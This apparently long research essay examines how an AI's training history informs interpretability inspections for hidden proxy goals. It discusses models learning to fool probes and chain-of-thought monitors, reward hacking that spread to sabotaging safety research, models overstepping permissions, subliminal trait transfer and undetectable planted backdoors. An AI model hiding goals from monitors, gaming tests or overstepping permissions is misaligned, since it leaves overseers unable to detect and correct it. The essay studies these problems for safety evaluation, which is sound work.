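The objection seems right if an inspector has only the objective to go on. All accounts that fit B's weights exactly imply the same training score, so the score gives no reason to prefer one of them. To choose, the inspector must also know something about which values this kind of training tends to produce, and the definition of the objective doesn't include that information.

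A hidden tie-break can also lead the evaluator to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the internals of each assistant fit "has a proxy goal" and "has no proxy goal" equally well. The inspectors should then tell her that they found a tie, and her starting figures of 40% for B and 5% for A should stay the same. If they instead break the tie by looking at how the company trained each assistant, they might report a proxy goal in B and none in A. If she treats these reports as readings from a tool that errs 10% of the time, she will raise B's figure to 86% and lower A's to 0.6%. She would go from thinking B eight times as likely as A to have a proxy goal to thinking it nearly 150 times as likely, without having learned anything new about either network.

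She can use B's training to weigh the two accounts if she has independent evidence of what such training produces. Suppose researchers trained 100 models with gameable tests, then put them in situations where a goal of passing tests and a mere habit lead to different behavior. If 75 turned out to have the goal and 25 only the habit, 3 to 1 would be a reasonable estimate of the odds that B has the goal. The researchers tested whether models learn to want what their training rewards instead of assuming it, so this reasoning is not circular. If they had found the goal in only 10 of the 100, the same reasoning would have favored the habit.

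The estimate's reliability depends on how similar B is to those models, and, as in CoinRun, sharing an objective may not make them similar enough. The evaluator would also want to compare their training data and the order of training. She should treat the 3 to 1 ratio as odds, since a quarter of the comparable models had no such goal.

Knowing how a model was trained can also help inspectors decide what to look for, even if they assume nothing about how often models learn their objectives. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers have no systematic way of choosing which algorithms to test. Knowing about the gameable tests gives B's inspectors a candidate account they might otherwise have missed, and they can then look for a situation where its predictions differ from those of its rivals. If they give B a task it can pass only by editing the tests, and B honestly reports that it could not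 finish, that counts against the account its training suggested.

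## When training changes how reliable an inspection is

The earlier calculations assumed that the inspection tool flags 90% of assistants with a proxy goal, regardless of how the company trained them. That assumption could fail if the company used the tool during training. Suppose B's developers ran the tool throughout training and lowered B's reward whenever it flagged something. B might have lost its proxy goal, or learned to represent it in a way the tool can't detect. Because the tool would flag nothing in either case, a clean result would no longer be good evidence that B has no proxy goal.

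Goodfire, an interpretability company that wants to use tools such as probes in training, concedes in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) that a model trained naively against a probe learns to fool it.

### A path that bypasses values

An inspection normally tells the evaluator something because the assistant's values affect the reading:

training → values → reading

Training against the tool adds a second path, on which training changes how the assistant represents things, and so changes the reading, without changing its values. Training then enters the calculation twice:

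odds after the reading = odds given T × [P(M | V, T) ÷ P(M | not V, T)]

Previously, T affected only the odds that B started with. Now it also affects the likelihood ratio.

Suppose training against the tool cuts its detection rate from 90% to 30%, and the tool still wrongly flags 10% of sound models. Of 1,000 models trained like B, 400 have a proxy goal. The tool misses 280 of these and clears 540 of the 600 sound models, so 280 of the 820 clean readings are wrong. A clean reading therefore lowers the probability that B has a proxy goal only from 40% to 34%.

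| Share of proxy goals the tool detects | Assistant A after a clean reading | Assistant B after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 23% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 34% |
| 10% | 5% | 40% |

At a detection rate of 10%, the tool flags sound and unsound models equally often, so its readings are useless. If only B's developers trained against the tool, its detection rate might fall to 30% for B alone. After one clean reading for each model, B's odds of having a proxy goal would then be about 89 times A's, compared with 12.7 times when the tool's error rates were the same for both.

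The evaluator may not know whether B's developers did this. If she thinks both possibilities are equally likely, a clean reading leaves her estimate for B at 23%. Learning the answer would move it to 34% or 6.9%, but she can't learn it from the reading, which is the same in both cases. Someone who understood all of B's weights wouldn't have this problem, because she wouldn't be relying on the tool. Anyone else needs access to the company's records or staff. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give the outside evaluator Apollo Research records of its training interventions, along with training data and copies of models saved during training.

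### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

Developers can use the tool without training against it. B's company could inspect each finished model, discard any that the tool flags, and train another from scratch until one passes. If every attempt independently has a 40% chance of producing a proxy goal, the accepted model has a 6.9% chance of having one, the same as if the first model had passed. The company would need 1.7 attempts on average.

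*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes this contrast with a less favorable starting point. In its example, developers have a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce misaligned models, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so developers who reject models that fail end up with an aligned model half the time. If they instead penalize failure during training, the chance probably stays near 10%. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the assumed rates, the 10% is a judgment about what training would do. It rests on the further assumption that every misaligned model that fails the test has weights very close to those of one that passes.

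The post also compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. Bob uses the same test but announces the sentence and the prize on a poster, so people who don't speak French look up the translation before they reach him.

Rejection uses the tool's output only to decide whether to keep a model, whereas gradient descent uses it to work out how to change each weight. A two-number example shows what can happen. Suppose that B's pull towards passing tests has strength *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are two activations, and that the tool reads only *a*. The tests reward a pull of 1, and the developers penalize whatever the tool detects, so training minimizes

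(*a* + *b* − 1)² + *a*²

If B starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the penalty reduces *a*. This makes the pull weaker than the tests reward, so training raises *b*. Training ends with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, where B's pull is as strong as it was at the start but the tool reads zero.

If the developers had also repaired the tests, so that the pull was no longer rewarded, only the *a*² term would be left. Training would bring *a* to 0, *b* would stay at 0, and the pull would be gone. So whether a penalty removes a goal or hides it depends partly on what the rest of the training rewards. Anthropic seems to have reasoned this way about Claude Mythos Preview. After employees saw early versions of the model overstep their permissions, Anthropic added training tasks that penalized such behavior. These tasks didn't reward finishing the work, because that might have encouraged the model to do the same things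 covertly.

Rejection has its own weakness, which is that attempts may not be independent. A commenter on the validation post expected the training ideas to succeed or fail together, because alignment may simply be easy or hard. Suppose B's 40% means that there is a 40% chance that gameable tests *always* produce a proxy goal and a 60% chance that they never do. A company that keeps retraining will eventually get a clean reading in either case, so an evaluator who learns only that the final model passed should stay at 40%. If she knows how many models failed first, she can do better:

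| Models flagged before the first clean reading | Chance that the accepted model has a proxy goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 86% |

If the attempts were independent, all three rows would show 6.9%. Real training methods probably fall somewhere in between, so the evaluator should ask about the training origin, including how many models were discarded.

Developers also rarely choose their next attempt at random. They adjust based on what failed, which is a slow kind of optimization. The validation post accepts this but notes that in ordinary machine learning, tuning a model to a validation score distorts the score much less than training on it does. Anthropic warns that frequently adjusting against an evaluation could have an effect similar to training on it, if developers have many ways to adjust. It says it keeps its main oversight, such as audits and monitoring, out of both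 training and the development of fixes. When oversight finds a problem, developers build a simple separate test that reproduces it, try fixes against that test, and draw the training data for the fix from a third source.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the validation post, rejects a sharp division between training on proxies and holding them in reserve. Almost anything developers train on correlates somewhat with alignment, so they are always training on some proxies for it. The reply holds that some proxies are more useful in training and others in reserve, and that those in reserve determine how well developers can measure alignment afterwards. The evaluator can accept this and still want to know which proxies B's company kept in reserve.

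### Tools that survive training

In principle, an inspection tool could keep giving correct answers even when developers train a model directly on its output. Hubinger calls this *robust-to-training transparency* in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. Suppose the tool indicates that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers add a penalty for that result. If the tool is robust, the penalty should not produce a model that still cares about gold coins without the tool detecting it.

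If the tool B's inspectors used were robust in this sense, training could not affect the reading by the second path, and the evaluator would not need to ask whether anyone had trained against the tool. But Hubinger wrote in 2022 that progress on robust tools was "essentially nonexistent", even for tools that examine only chosen parts of a model. He thought the best way to build one would be to understand each change gradient descent makes to the model as it happens. Researchers could then check whether a change that improved the tool's output had made the model easier to interpret or had exploited a flaw in the tool.

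He expects gradient descent to be easier to withstand than a model that deliberately tries to deceive its inspectors. Gradient descent takes small local steps that researchers could study, while a capable model could change how it thinks just from reading that interpretability tools exist. He grants that some considerations point the other way, such as gradient descent having more direct access to a model's internals than the model does.

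A tool that can't detect deliberate deception may still help prevent it, if the tool stays reliable when a model is trained against it. Developers could train against something easier to check that deception requires. Hubinger's example is planning far ahead. This works only if a model can't become deceptive without such planning, and he notes that a model that plans only a short way ahead might get around the restriction by cooperating with later versions of itself.

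### The dispute over training on interpretability

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts favors both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Mowshowitz calls the practice "the Most Forbidden Technique" and says developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need the other evidence to tell when the model is misbehaving.

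Yudkowsky's "partly" matters to the evaluator, because a method that removed most proxy goals might be worth using even if it weakened the evidence. Among the 1,000 models trained like B, the tool would originally have flagged 360 of the 400 with a proxy goal. Suppose that training against the tool makes every model pass, removing the goal from half of those 360 and hiding it in the rest. Including the 40 that the tool missed, 220 of the 1,000 would still have a proxy goal. B's chance of having one would fall from 40% to 22%, but none of that drop would come from the clean reading, because every model would get one. To match the 6.9% that B's developers could reach by rejecting flagged models, training would have to remove the goal from about 92% of the 360. However, rejection costs more when training runs are expensive, and it doesn't help if nearly every attempt has the goal.

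Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI alignment, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he calls the straightforward version of this training almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, unless tools someday become so good that no problematic thoughts can escape detection, which he considers unlikely.

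He defends a design that he believes the human brain uses. People are moved when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so he infers that the brain's reward system responds to the contents of beliefs. In his simplified picture, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change to make better predictions, and desires change in response to reward. A tool could then read the beliefs and adjust the reward, and this would change only the desires, so nothing would directly push the beliefs to become harder to read.

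In a correction added in February 2026, Byrnes imagined a system that already has two deceptive plans available, only one of which sets off the tool. Reward would not create the undetected plan, but if the system happened to try it, the plan would escape the penalty and the system would use it more often. The system might also move toward such a plan gradually if partial versions earned some reward. Byrnes still thinks the design is worth studying and much less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe, but he does not claim that it will work.

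His defense doesn't cover Assistant B, because he thinks a major difference between brains and language models is that brains store beliefs and desires separately. One commenter suggested applying the reward only to the weights responsible for a model's desires, but admitted that such weights may not exist.

Goodfire is more optimistic about existing models. It trained a model to make fewer false statements, using rewards from a probe that ran on a frozen copy of the model. Training could not alter the network the probe was reading, so the setup is somewhat like Byrnes's design. Goodfire says that after long training the probe could still detect false statements even in the trained model. This is encouraging, but the company has a stake in the method, and a goal like B's, which the tests keep rewarding, may be harder to deal with.

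Goodfire also proposes using different tools for training and for the final inspection. The training tools would have to use little compute, but the final inspection could be slow and thorough. If the final tool still detected 90% of proxy goals, a clean reading would lower B to 6.9%. But Goodfire accepts that the most successful current tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so training a model to satisfy one might weaken the others. Researchers could measure this by training models against one tool and checking how much worse the others become.

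### Written reasoning as a parallel case

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This *chain of thought* is output and therefore not mechanistic evidence, but developers read it for signs of misbehavior. Training can make it less reliable in the same way. If a grader lowers the reward when B writes "I'll just print the expected answers", B may stop cheating or may only stop writing down its plan to cheat.

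According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, guidelines that OpenAI published on September 29, 2026 say automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before release.

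Anthropic has a similar policy but has failed to keep to it. In April 2026 it reported that it does not train against monitoring of a model's reasoning or activations, but listed two exceptions for Mythos Preview. First, some training data was based on earlier models' transcripts, and filters with access to reasoning had screened it. Second, a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that computed rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to office tasks, graphical interface tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks, and it also affected two earlier models. Anthropic was unsure how the error had affected the model's reasoning, but thought it had plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down.

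*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a separate, earlier error that exposed less than 0.01% of samples for one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood thinks that reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the larger error. A random sample of 100 would include at least one exposed episode 99.98% of the time if 8% of episodes were exposed, but only about 1% of the time if 0.01% were.

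The problem continued after April. According to Webull, Anthropic later estimated that reasoning had leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Webull also reports that new controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%.

Training may change a model's reasoning even when graders never see it. One of Redwood's researchers guesses that these accidents were not the main way training has affected the reasoning of Anthropic's models. He suggests that the models don't sharply distinguish reasoning from answers, so training on the answers can also change the reasoning. An evaluator who hears that no grader saw B's reasoning should trust it more than she otherwise would, but she can't assume that training didn't affect it.

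### Error rates from planted traits

Even if nobody trained B against the tool, the evaluator has to know where the 90% detection rate came from. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means much less when the evaluation detects 60% of problems than when it detects 99%.

Researchers usually measure a detection rate on model organisms, which they know have a proxy goal because they trained it into them. An evaluator who ignores B's training but relies on the 90% figure is therefore still relying on facts about how other models were trained.

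The figure can be wrong in two ways. First, it may rest on very few models. If the tool caught the proxy goal in 9 of 10 model organisms, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. After a clean reading, the chance that B has a proxy goal could then be from 0.2% to 25%. If the tool caught 90 of 100, the interval is roughly 82% to 95%, and B's chance is between 4% and 12%.

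The second problem is that planted goals may be easier or harder to detect than goals that arise in ordinary training, and more model organisms would not solve it. Some evidence suggests that planted goals are easier to detect. The traces that Minder and colleagues found in narrowly trained models shrank when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. If B picked up a goal from a few flawed tests during long and varied training, the traces might be much fainter. But researchers have trained some model organisms to conceal their goals. If B has a proxy goal and training never rewarded B for hiding it, that goal might be easier to detect than theirs.

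Developers test their methods on known cases. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor, which reads transcripts rather than activations, on realistic examples of models gaming their rewards. It flagged about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe problem. However, AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* mentions a study in which Anthropic's alignment audit did not detect a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic nevertheless argued in April that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview. One failure doesn't refute this, since a method that works 90% of the time will sometimes fail. But the claim also requires some reason to think that misalignment from Mythos Preview's ordinary training would look like the misalignment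 in the known cases.

The validation post includes this limit in its example, where the test's error rates hold only for models that developers trained using ideas from their list. A detection rate is measured on some population of models, and the evaluator has to judge whether B belongs to it. If researchers measured the 90% on models that acquired their goals from gameable tests, it is probably a fair guide to B. If they measured it on models that learned a planted goal from documents describing it, she might do better to assume 60%, which would leave the probability for B at 23% after a clean reading. To choose between these figures, she needs to know how the company trained B and how the researchers trained their comparison models.

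Researchers could instead calibrate the tool on models with no planted goals. They might train several hundred assistants with gameable tests, then use long behavioral testing to find out which ones acquired a proxy goal. This would answer part of the objection, but the testing would miss any goal that didn't show up in behavior. If goals that stay hidden in tests are also harder to find in the weights, the measured detection rate would still overstate the tool's chance of finding a proxy goal in an assistant like B, which behaved perfectly in every test before its release.

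## What training records add to an inspection

The evaluator rarely knows the training origin directly. She has a training record, made up of what the company tells her about how it trained an assistant and what she can document herself. Inspectors can use the record to decide where to look, to find something they missed, or to help predict how the assistant will change after the inspection.

A training record that only tells inspectors where to look may be redundant once they have looked. Suppose B's record mentions tests that could be gamed, so inspectors search B for a goal of passing tests. If the search settles whether B has that goal, the evaluator no longer needs to know what prompted it. The record adds to the inspection only if it would still change her opinion afterward, either about B as it is now or about what B will become.

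### Telling inspectors where to look

*Training-data attribution* is the search for the training examples responsible for something a model does. An example's *influence score* estimates how different the behavior would have been without that example. Suppose a network has one weight, which starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards that example's target value. If three examples have targets of 1, 2 and 6, in that order, the weight goes to 0.5, then 1.25, then 3.625. Without the last example it would have stopped at 1.25, so that example's influence on the weight is 2.375.

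If the same example had come first, its influence would have been only 0.75, because the later examples would have partly undone its effect. Its average influence over all six possible orders is 1.5. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse how an example affected a particular model in its actual training run with how it would affect a model if developers reshuffled the data and trained again. The evaluator is judging B, not other models that B's company might have made, so she needs the example's effect in the actual run. To work that out, she has to know the order of the data as well as its content.

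Nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every example, so researchers estimate influence from slopes. Each time the model trains on an example, the update shifts its weights in some direction. If a shift in that direction also makes the model likelier to print expected answers, the example gets a positive score for that behavior:

influence ≈ sum, over every update on the example, of weight change × slope of the behavior

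TracIn, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues survey, works roughly like this. Its estimates can be poor for early examples. In the one-weight network with the 6 at the start, it estimates the 6's influence as 3 when the true influence is 0.75, because it ignores how much of the 6's effect the later examples undo.

The "behavior" in the formula can also be the strength of an internal feature, and Kowal and colleagues used a similar approach in 2026 to link training data to internal concepts. Inspectors who found an unexplained feature in B could look for the training examples that had strengthened it. If those examples were programs that earned points by printing expected outputs, the inspectors would have a good idea of what to test next. Vetter and colleagues' search for the stories behind persona features, described earlier, served the same purpose.

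Researchers can also use a model's internals to forecast what data will do to it. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues had a model answer questions under instructions that called for a trait, such as flattery, and under instructions that called for the opposite. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers gave a direction for the trait. They then measured how much further along this direction a set of training answers lay than the answers the model would have given. If the training answers averaged 5 and the model's own answers averaged 2, for example, the data should pull the model towards flattery. These differences predicted fairly well how much the trait grew after fine-tuning on the data.

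Such a forecast is most useful before training, because inspectors can later measure the finished model along the same direction and use that measurement instead. The method also covers only traits that someone has thought to define.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspectors can easily miss a trait if nothing in the training data resembles it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In the procedure described by Nief, Fu and colleagues in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instruct a *teacher* model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a *student*, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favorite animal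 much more often than before. The method can also pass on misaligned behavior, according to *Subliminal Steering* (2026).

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on the sum of the two weights, while its liking for cats depends only on the second. Both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. Instructing the teacher to love cats has the same effect as raising its second weight to 1, which also changes its number output to 1. Training the student to match that output raises both its weights equally, to 0.5 each. The student now has half the teacher's liking for cats, although it never saw anything about cats. If the student's numbers had depended on its first weight and a third one, it would have learned to match the teacher's numbers without changing its second weight.

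Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if a teacher and student start with the same weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher produces moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the data are about (explained in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, 2026). *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) fits this result. It reports that students imitate their teachers' individual activations more than any broader meaning.

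In practice, shared starting weights seem to matter a great deal, but they are not as strictly necessary as the theorem might suggest. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students with others that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students that started out identical to their teacher's original model came to favor the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When student and teacher had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different order, only 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points, although one student gained 61.

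Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights but not when they trained the whole student, while Tang and colleagues and *Subliminal Steering* both report it when training the whole student. The effect can also depend heavily on wording. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, students trained under an instruction that called them ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of their answers under that instruction, but in 0.9% when the instruction called them Qwen, the name of the model they were copies of. An inspector who recorded activations under the wrong instruction could have found nothing. A preference that depends so much on one line of text is hardly a value as defined here, but B might have a worse preference that depends on something more common.

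A good inspection can often catch these traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a *weight lens*, which shows which words are favored by the change that fine-tuning made to a student's weights. It identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that did not show up when the researchers used the student to help generate images. But using it requires the base model, so inspectors must know which model the company started from and have a copy of it.

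The lens also identifies a topic but not an attitude to it. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). An evaluator who had read in the record that the teacher hated cats would have predicted the wrong attitude. When the researchers asked which animal the students hated, two of the three hardly ever named a cat, while the third did so in 60% of its answers. All three had the same kind of training, so the evaluator would have had to examine the students themselves to tell them apart.

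Egan and colleagues can find an inherited trait without guessing what it is, but they need more from the company. The teacher has to generate data for several unrelated tasks, and the researchers fine-tune the same base model separately on each. They then look for a direction that all the weight changes share. Suppose three tasks move the weights by 0.9, 1 and 1.1 units towards the trait, and by 4, 10 and 4 units towards some general skill. The average change is six times larger for the skill. But dividing each average by its variance across tasks gives 150 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill, so the trait stands out. The researchers can then exaggerate the change in that direction and see what the model starts to talk about.

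In tests with planted animal preferences, this method recovered the preferences without needing them specified in advance. But it always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no trait to pass on. It can also fail if the tasks require the trait, or if only some of the data transmit it.

Inspectors could therefore catch many inherited traits if they had the base model or further data from the teacher. Without these, the training record can give them additional evidence. Suppose A's company trained it partly on programs written by an older assistant, and researchers later found a proxy goal in that assistant. The evaluator might reasonably raise her starting estimate for A from 5% to 20%. A clean reading from the tool that errs 10% of the time would then lower her estimate to 2.7%, compared with 0.6% if she had not known about the older assistant.

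Testing the older assistant would not tell her exactly how much it had passed on. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that mentioned it. When they moved these statements from the end of each document to the start, the teachers were about as biased, but their students picked up substantially less of the preference. The researchers conclude that finding out what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data as well as the preference it expresses. Inspecting the teachers' internals might have revealed the same difference, but this experiment compared training data only with behavior.

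Reading the students' data would not have helped much either. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained when the researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. The training record is useful here because it identifies which model generated the data.

### The same conduct under a different instruction

The instructions developers give a model during training can change what it learns from its own behavior. The most relevant evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), in which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic rewarded a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways unrelated to passing tests, such as sabotaging safety research, which is another case of emergent misalignment. When the instructions said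 that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior did not appear. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to be the sort of character that defies its developers when it cheats against their wishes, but not when it cheats with their permission.

Developers now do this deliberately. In *inoculation prompting*, they edit the training examples to include an instruction calling for an unwanted behavior, hoping the model will not show the behavior when the instruction is absent. An October 2025 post on the method by Mallen and several co-authors is subtitled "Instructing models to misbehave at train-time can improve run-time behavior". Anthropic used the method as a backup for Mythos Preview, in case its other checks missed tasks that rewarded bad behavior.

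So knowing B's training objective may not be enough. Two versions of B could have had the same tests, earned the same scores and cheated equally often, and differ only in a sentence at the top of each task. If that sentence permitted B to print the expected answers, the evaluator's 40% might be far too high. She could not learn this from a record that described the reward in detail but left out the instructions.

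A good inspection might reveal the difference. The two versions would act differently in new situations, so their weights must differ, and a complete reading of the weights would show how. Current tools may be good enough for this case, since the toxic persona feature and the Jacobian lens both revealed signs of training on cheating. A fair test would give inspectors both versions without telling them which one had permission to cheat. If they could reliably tell which was more dangerous, the evaluator would not need to know about the sentence granting permission.

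Inspections may face a more fundamental limit when somebody tries to hide something. Theorists have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person who trains certain simple networks can plant a property that no feasible search of the weights will find. Ordinary training is unlikely to hide a goal so well. But an evaluator worried about sabotage may learn more from a record of who could alter the training than from an inspection that finds nothing.

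### Copies saved during training

The most detailed records include *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Biderman and colleagues object to studying finished models alone. They want researchers to judge their understanding by whether they can predict a property before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces what they want.

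Some of their examples involve causes that are hard to establish from a finished model. The attention heads that copy earlier words, for instance, form abruptly early in training, just as the model gets better at learning from its prompt. Other researchers noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax. By changing when it developed, they confirmed that it led to a later jump in grammatical ability. This would be harder to establish from the finished model alone, which has both the representation and the ability. Similarly, if B's cheating had risen sharply soon after an "expected output" feature formed, inspectors would have more reason to think the feature was responsible.

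Checkpoints also let inspectors check their tools. Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders give plausible interpretations even of networks with random weights. If inspectors find the same apparent feature in B before training, they should doubt that it is good evidence of what B learned.

The evidence most often cited for the value of checkpoints concerns memorization. Language models can repeat some passages of their training data word for word, and developers want to know in advance which ones. Biderman and others found that partly trained copies of a large model predicted what it would memorize better than smaller, fully trained models did. They take this to suggest that a training run contains information that comparing finished models does not reveal. But they did not compare the checkpoints with the large model's own final weights, and someone who has the finished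 model can test which passages it repeats. The forecasts were also not good enough for practical use, and predicting memorization remains an open problem.

A checkpoint can still correct an imperfect reading of the final model. Suppose the tool flags a copy of B saved halfway through training but clears the finished B. Among 1,000 models trained like B, the tool would flag 420 at the halfway point, and 360 of those would have a proxy goal. Suppose later training removes the goal from half of these 360 and hides it in the other half, and the tool then clears all 420. The finished B would have a 43% chance of having a proxy goal, because 180 of the 420 would still have one. An evaluator who saw only the final reading and assumed the usual error rates would estimate 6.9%.

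### Values after the inspection

Companies often continue training a model after someone has inspected it, and the training objective then still matters even if the inspection was perfect. The network with a single weight is again an example. Its weight moved from 1 to 1.4 in one step with the loss (*w* − 3)² and a step size of 0.1. It would have moved by the same amount with the loss (*w* − 5)² and a step size of 0.05. Any inspection would give the same reading for the two resulting networks because they are identical, but if training continues, one will end up near 3 and the other near 5.

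With a perfect reading of B's weights, the evaluator could learn B's current values without knowing its past training, but she couldn't learn how future training will change them. B's past objective would then matter only as evidence about the objective its company will use next. If the company still uses the gameable tests, she knows something about how B's values may change. If it has replaced them, she should ask about the new tests instead.

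What further training does to a model also depends on the model. Tang and colleagues had checkpoints from the same training run teach one another a preference through lists of numbers. Some were good teachers but poor students, and others were the reverse. The researchers predicted how much of the preference would pass between two checkpoints by multiplying one number for the teacher by another for the student, then correcting for how close together the two were in training. This explained 90% to 97% of the variation in pairs they had held back. To predict what B will learn next, the evaluator would want to know both what the new data can teach and how readily B will learn it. By inspecting B, she could in principle find out how readily it will learn, but not what data it will get.

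A system's motives might also change while its weights stay the same. In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Mallen argues that an AI with mostly benign motives at release could develop dangerous ones in use. It might adopt a misaligned goal only in rare situations that testers never tried, such as an unusually ambitious task, and the goal might then spread to other copies through shared code or stored memories. Ambitious long-term goals would be especially likely to spread, because a system with such a goal would have reason to get other copies to work towards it too. Mallen thought this was quite unlikely for the models of the time, which were not reliable or stealthy enough, but expected the danger to grow.

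One could object that such a system's values have not changed. Its weights still determine how it responds to anything it reads, so perhaps it was always disposed to adopt new goals in certain circumstances. That seems right on the definition used here, but it makes the inspectors' job harder, because they would have to find out both what B aims at now and which inputs could change that aim.

B's training record could show which situations B encountered in training, and therefore where there is the least evidence about its motives. But the evaluator would also need records of how B is used, including what it reads and stores. Redwood Research wants companies to assess whether a model's motives will remain stable throughout deployment, since most risk reports implicitly assume they will.

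### When the record is wrong

A training record can be wrong, just as a reading of a system's weights can. According to A's record, reviewers checked every program. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they did not and that A's training was as gameable as B's. Before inspecting A, the evaluator should then put the chance that it has a proxy goal at 12% instead of 5%. After a clean reading from the tool that errs 10% of the time, that chance would be 1.5%, more than twice the earlier figure of 0.6%.

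Even training records published for other researchers to use can contain mistakes. PolyPythia is a collection of small models for studying how chance differences in training affect the result. Tang and colleagues found that some of these models had the same random starting weights when they were supposed to have different ones. They had to train replacements before they could test whether subliminal learning requires a shared starting point.

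Records can also be incomplete because developers don't know everything their training rewarded, so a company's list of known loopholes is probably too short. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its tasks for loopholes and for rewards that conflicted with the instructions. It found and fixed many problems, but it knows it missed some and has not measured what share the check catches. Its monitor during training did not reliably detect when a model completed only the part of a task that would be graded, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. The monitor also failed to flag one cheat because an inoculation prompt had described it as permissible.

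The record may also describe the objective the developers intended instead of the one they implemented. Anthropic meant to keep its models' written reasoning away from the code that computed rewards, but the error described earlier exposed some of that reasoning to the code during the training of three models before anyone noticed. A record that relied on the stated policy would have been wrong about the training during that time. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* suggests checking directly by altering a model's reasoning, leaving the rest of the transcript alone, and seeing whether the reward changes.

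In the comments, one reader doubted that the exposure had made any difference, because the reward in office and interface tasks should depend only on whether the model completed the task. Another replied that a grading model might well penalize a stated intention to cheat, even if its main purpose was to check the result. Anthropic's policy isn't enough to resolve this disagreement, but the scores the graders gave might be.

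B's record could have the same flaw. The company might have written that it rewarded B for working software, because it wanted working software and believed its tests measured that. An evaluator who relied on this description would give B the same starting figure as A. She would need to see the tests, or a sample of the programs that passed them, to find out that a program could earn full marks by printing the expected answers.

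## Whether a system's history is part of what its values are

So far, B's training has mattered only as evidence about its weights, so someone who understood the weights completely would not need to know about the training. But some philosophers hold that what a desire is for depends partly on how the system came to have it. Similarly, a perfectly forged banknote has the same paper and ink as a genuine one, so examining the two notes can't show which is genuine, because that depends on who printed them. If desires depend on history in this way, someone could understand every weight in B and still not know what B wants.

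These theories conflict with the definition used here, which treats values as stable internal causes. That definition suits an evaluator who needs to know what B will do. The philosophers could reply that the definition leaves out what makes an internal cause a desire *for* something.

### What a state was selected to do

A theory of mental content tries to explain how a pattern of activity in a brain or a machine can be about something, as thoughts and desires are. A good theory has to allow for mistakes, and the simplest one, that a state represents whatever causes it, has trouble doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused her "cat" state, so on the simplest theory that state represents cats or crumpled paper, and she has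 made no mistake.

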